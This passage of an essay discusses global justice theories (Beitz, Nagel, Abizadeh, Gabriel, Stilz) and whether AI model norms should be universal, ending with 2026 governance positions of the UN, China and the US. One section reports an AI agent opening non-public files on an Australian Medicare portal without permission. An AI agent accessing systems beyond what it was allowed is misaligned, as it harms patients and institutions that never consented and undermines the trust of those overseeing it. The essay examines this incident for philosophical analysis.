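If one of a model's 190 versions is lax about nerve agents, anyone who wants to make one can use that version, and the victims may live anywhere. A rude version, by contrast, affects only its own users. So the case for a single norm depends less on whether engineers can divide a model than on how the resulting versions affect outsiders.

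### Duties between people who use the same model

AI today offers many examples of the economic interdependence on which Beitz based his argument. Workers in Kenya have labelled violent text for OpenAI, factories in Taiwan make the chips, users everywhere supply feedback, and most of the revenue goes to American companies. If taking part in a scheme of cooperation gives people a claim to fair terms, a labeller in Nairobi has that claim, and her nationality should not reduce it.

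In *Cosmopolitan Ideals and National Sentiment* (1983), Beitz himself stopped relying on cooperation. He argued that people belong behind a global veil of ignorance because they can form a plan of life and a sense of justice, whether or not they trade with each other. If he was right, worldwide deployment adds nothing to anyone's basic moral claim. A farmer in Mali who has never used a chatbot has the same claim as an engineer who uses one all day. Deployment would matter only practically, because it lets one company treat millions of people well or badly.

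Nagel's view that equal justice requires a shared coercive order counts against both versions of the argument. *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) argues that force alone does not create demands of equal justice. A state also makes its laws in its members' name, so they are supposed to make the laws as well as be subject to them. Trade does not put people in this position, and neither do bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which deal with states rather than individuals.

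OpenAI's rules fall well short of Nagel's test. Users can switch to a rival without being punished, and the company does not claim to legislate on their behalf. On Nagel's view, a Malian could not call it unjust that a chatbot works worse for him than for a Swede. He could complain if it helped the police hunt him down for his opinions, because Nagel accepted that basic rights do not depend on shared institutions. Nagel's view therefore threatens the claim to equal service much more than it threatens red lines.

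The philosopher A. J. Julius objected in 2006 that this rewards tyrants, since a ruler who stopped pretending to govern in his subjects' name would escape the demands of justice. Nagel had partly anticipated this objection. He thought that even a colonial regime acts in its subjects' name, in a broad sense, if it expects them to uphold its laws and claims to serve their interests. OpenAI claims to work for the benefit of all humanity, so a broad reading might cover it too, but it still wouldn't be forcing anyone to comply. When a benefits office uses the model to assess claims, for example, the claimant's own state does the forcing, and Nagel would assign the duty of equal treatment to that state.

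The political philosopher Arash Abizadeh rejected this way of limiting justice in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (2007). He distinguished the site of justice (the things its principles apply to) from its scope (the people whose claims count). Rawls had made society's main institutions the site, partly because their effects on people's lives are deep and pervasive. Abizadeh replied that if that is the reason, institutions with such effects across borders bring everyone they affect into the scope. He added that justice may require people to build institutions that don't yet exist. Two villages that share a stream but have no water court can still wrong each other, and the lack of a court is part of what they need to fix.

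If Abizadeh is right, how deeply AI affects people's lives matters greatly. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI now belongs to society's basic structure wherever it helps decide who gets bail, a loan or welfare. Following Rawls, he gave two tests. One is the profound and pervasive impact that Abizadeh had in mind. The other is background justice, which means preventing many separate transactions from together leaving some people so badly off that they must accept whatever terms the powerful offer.

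A credit-scoring system meets both tests. It can produce the risk it predicts, because a borrower it labels risky pays more interest and becomes more likely to default. Gabriel concluded that those who deploy such systems must test them before deployment, explain in plain language how they perform, and give reasons for them that people with different beliefs could accept. The systems must also respect basic liberties and do as much as they can for the worst-off.

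Gabriel was less sure about systems outside these institutions. Search and recommendation tools probably affect people deeply enough, but he left open whether background justice depends on them. A chatbot that answers a resident's question about gay rights is more like a search tool than a credit-scoring system. He still thought citizens have a claim to be consulted about any technology with a big enough impact, wherever it operates.

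Gabriel's essay is about the citizens of one society, and its argument does not extend easily to the whole world. Suppose the same company's model assesses welfare claims in Denmark and teaches pupils in Kenya. Danes and Kenyans may then each have a claim against the company, much as two tenants of the same landlord do, but it doesn't follow that they have claims on each other. Danish benefit rules don't affect Kenyans, and most of the inequality a Danish claimant could complain about comes from Danish law.

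Claims across borders become more plausible when the terms one country gets affect what another country gets. A company with limited staff may postpone its work on Bhojpuri because a richer customer wants better Danish. It may also apply one demanding market's law everywhere because that is cheaper, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect" when the market is the European Union. If a company stopped discussing a subject worldwide to satisfy one large government, a user in Peru would lose the answer because of a law she had no vote on. Beitz and Abizadeh have a strong argument in these cases. When a model's effects stay inside one country, their argument supports a claim against the company but gives foreigners little reason to demand a share in the decision.

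### An agent on an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself rather than only answering questions, so its mistakes can affect people who have never used it. Australians without a ChatGPT account had no settings to adjust, and even an Australian version of ChatGPT would not have protected them, because its rules would not have applied to an agent that someone was running for another purpose.

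Worldwide deployment of AI looks like an ideal case for the all-affected principle. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) call for structures that let people affected by AI influence its regulation. They think this will take robust law as well as voluntary principles, and they worry that powerful states and companies will otherwise entrench the existing global hierarchy.

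Influence could mean many things. Stilz defines the principle narrowly, as a right to vote or to have some similar direct influence, and a world vote would have given Australians very little. About 28 million of the world's 8.3 billion people live in Australia, or one in 300. Suppose we weight votes by how much the decision affects each voter, and count each Australian a hundred times. They would still have only about a quarter of the votes:

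(28 million × 100) ÷ (28 million × 100 + 8.27 billion) ≈ 0.25.

Someone would also have to decide that an Australian's stake was a hundred times a Canadian's rather than ten times or a thousand.

Australian and American law both forbid unauthorized access to computers, so nobody needs a world vote to establish that agents should stay out of files they have no permission to open. The difficulty was getting an agent to follow an uncontroversial norm. After such an incident, Australians need prompt notice, an investigator whom the company must answer, and compensation for anyone harmed. Stilz suggests that international bodies with such oversight powers might reserve a proportionate share of seats for non-Western states.

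A vote on how much risk to accept would make more sense. Giving AI agents more freedom makes them more useful to the developer's customers, but part of the risk falls on hospitals and government offices that never agreed to it. The developer should not be the only one to decide whether the benefit justifies the risk.

Stilz would still deny that being affected is enough to entitle someone to a vote. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more people than it had students and faculty, and if applicants could vote on admissions, they would presumably vote to admit themselves. Outsiders could outvote a small people in the same way. If an indigenous nation trained a model on recordings of its elders and let only its members use it, the linguists and companies it turned away would be affected by the decision and might well outnumber the members. The nation should still be free to refuse them,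 because they have no right to the recordings. Australians do have a right to keep intruders out of Medicare's files, and this right explains their complaint better than the fact that the agent affected them.

Whose right it is depends partly on what was in the files. If they contained patients' records, each patient has an individual complaint. If they contained only technical documents, no patient lost any privacy, but an intruder still entered an institution that Australians run together, and a defender of peoples could fairly say that Australia was wronged. A chatbot's answer mostly affects the person who asked, whereas an agent acts on other people's property and records. As companies deploy more agents, more of their norms will affect outsiders, and the argument from harm will get stronger.

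### A foreign company's influence as a reason for self-rule

Defenders of self-determination can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts:

1. People should be able to shape the institutions that shape their lives.
2. Models from a foreign company increasingly influence a country's schools, courts and public offices.
3. The country's people have little power over that company.
4. So the more the models influence those institutions, the stronger the people's claim to control how they work there.

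Many developing countries describe their situation in these terms. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, warns that these countries may become dependent on foreign AI systems, including some trained on their own national data. South Centre adds that a handful of large economies cannot decide how to govern AI on their own. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports a harsher statement by two civil-society coalitions, which call the current course of AI neocolonial and claim that American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. That figure comes from campaigners and measures computing power, not influence over schools.

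Cosmopolitans might offer such a people a vote in a world body, but an example from Stilz shows why they might not welcome it. American troops occupied part of Germany after the Second World War. Suppose the United States had annexed its zone after a referendum in which Germans and Americans had equal votes and the American majority approved it. The annexation would still have been illegitimate, because a fair vote does not show that the voters belong in one electorate. Similarly, if all the world's users voted on how the tutor in Danish schools should behave, Danes would be ruled by everybody else instead of by a Californian company.

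Stilz also explains why good rules would not make up for this. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled the department, even to appoint the candidate she preferred. She values deciding with her colleagues by procedures they all accept. A nation can value its school system in the same way.

Cosmopolitans can reply with Abizadeh's argument, quoted by Stilz, that the self-determination of separate peoples derives from that of a "global demos", meaning all human beings as one political body. He reasons that no group can settle its own borders fairly without the people it leaves out, so everyone must have a part in drawing them. Stilz answers that if a world majority voted to dissolve the Navajo Nation and merge its members into a larger state, the Navajo would have no reason to regard the decision as binding. Her example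 is persuasive about existing peoples with working institutions, but Abizadeh's argument is stronger when the boundary itself is in dispute, for instance when two peoples both claim the right to decide how a model describes the same territory.

The argument for self-rule does not justify a government in hiding facts from the resident who asks about gay rights. For Stilz, self-determination depends on basic rights and on citizens being able to form their judgments freely, which is hard without the relevant facts.

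It is also unclear how much it matters that a company is foreign. A Danish company that nobody in Denmark could hold to account would dominate Danes too. Foreign ownership makes the domination worse mainly because the Danish parliament has less power over a head office in San Francisco, and because the company can more easily afford to lose Denmark as a customer.

Worldwide deployment can strengthen the case for self-rule by increasing a model's influence on a country's own institutions. It can also strengthen the case for common rules by increasing the model's effects on people outside that country. Which consideration matters more depends on the norm.

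### Which norms have to be universal?

The table covers what happens to outsiders if one country adopts a lax or unusual norm. "Spillover" means serious harm to people outside that country. "Individual rights" means the norm protects something each person can claim, even if all the harm stays within the country.

| Norm | Effect on outsiders | Basis for a universal norm |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber misuse | Severe, and one lax version may be enough | Spillover |
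| Privacy and persecution | Usually small, but serious for exiles | Individual rights |
| Factual accuracy | Small on most subjects, large in an epidemic | Individual rights, sometimes also spillover |
| Public morality | Mostly offence | Neither |
| Style and manners | Almost none | Neither |

People who reject cosmopolitanism can accept the first row. A government that cares only about its own citizens has good reason to want other countries' models not to help anyone attack its power grid. Worldwide deployment is therefore a strong argument for universal norms on weapons and cyber misuse, but the argument doesn't depend on the equal worth of all human beings.

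When a model helps the police find dissidents, most of the victims live in the country whose government asked for the help, so an argument based on harm crossing borders doesn't cover them. They have a claim because persecution wrongs them wherever they live, which was true before chatbots existed. But with worldwide deployment, one company's decision can now make persecution easier or harder in a hundred countries.

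Factual accuracy is the category that governments and cosmopolitans will fight over. A rule that keeps the resident from learning what Spanish law says about marriage withholds facts she may need for her own life, so it belongs under accuracy even though her government would call her question a matter of public morality. That makes it different from a rule about whether a chatbot may write erotic stories. Withholding facts can also have spillover, since a government that makes models hide a disease outbreak endangers its neighbours.

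A conservative government might reply that immorality also spills over, because its young people read what foreign chatbots write. But if offence counted as spillover, Swedes and Indonesians could each demand a say over chatbots in the other's country, and nobody would govern themselves. Stilz counts only effects on people's "justice-related interests", which do not include a dislike of what strangers read.

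"Neither" in the last two rows means only that worldwide use of the same model does not strengthen the cosmopolitan case on these subjects. It does not imply that a national majority may impose its taste on everyone.

### Official positions in 2026

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the General Assembly established it by consensus in resolution 79/325, and nearly 170 states took part. The resolution gave governments and others a place to deliberate without replacing existing bodies such as the G7 and G20. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the dialogue for giving "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's official announcement, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

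Although countries have the seats, the co-chairs attribute rights to persons in their account of the results. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging. One was that everyone must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life. The others were AI's promise and wide implications, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, and the need for cooperation, since no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

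Delegations' statements suggest less agreement on human rights. As EJIL: Talk! points out, the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, yet Uruguay's delegation read out the Group of 77's statement (2026). Silence in a joint text is weak evidence that the members oppose human rights, since it may only mean that they could not agree on wording. But Uruguay's case does show that a country can lose part of its message when a bloc speaks for it, much as a dissenter can when her government speaks for her.

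Governments also had different priorities from the other participants. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports the UN's summary of more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The people who write to the UN are not a representative sample of humanity, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a government shares its people's priorities.

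Some participants wanted to move faster on rights. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) quotes the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, as saying that countries need not wait for all 193 member states to agree, and that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Genocide Convention should guide their safeguards. The Freedom Online Coalition, which has 41 member countries, also wanted AI governance to be based on human rights law, according to *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (Media Rights Agenda, 2026). The next dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

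Ten days after the Geneva meeting, China's president opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) proposed a global framework based on openness, security under human control, mutual learning between civilizations, and cooperation in which the United Nations has an important role. He called for a "people-centered approach", but his four points concern countries, civilizations and humanity, and he doesn't mention individual rights in any of them.

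Xi's third point bears most directly on the values in AI models. He said AI should not undermine the diversity of civilizations or the uniqueness of countries' cultures. He then said "humanity's common values" must shape the values of AI. A universal baseline with national variation could satisfy both, but he did not explain who would define the common values. He also described cultures as belonging to countries, which leaves out the Sámi and any minority whose culture differs from the one its government promotes.

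The conference's closing text, published in Beijing Review as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), called for a balance between "national interests and global well-being" and for urgent action on the unfair distribution of power, so that countries of the Global South benefit equally. It treats fairness as a matter between countries. Xi also announced practical help, including 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminars over five years, and the launch of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A poor country may find this help more useful than a declaration, but if it gets its training and tools from China, it could become dependent on a different supplier.

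The United States took the opposite view of global institutions. At a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He objected to bureaucracy and centralized control. According to New Kerala's *US Rejects Global AI Control, Pushes Sovereign Tech Stack at Delhi Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance should remain local and fit each nation's interests.

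Kratsios combined this apparent support for self-determination with a pitch for American products. New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he urged other nations to seek "real AI sovereignty" by building on American technology. A country that followed his advice would answer to no world regulator, but it would still depend on American companies, and where it used their models it would start from rules their employees had written. His proposal protects states from global institutions without giving their peoples a say over the norms they import.
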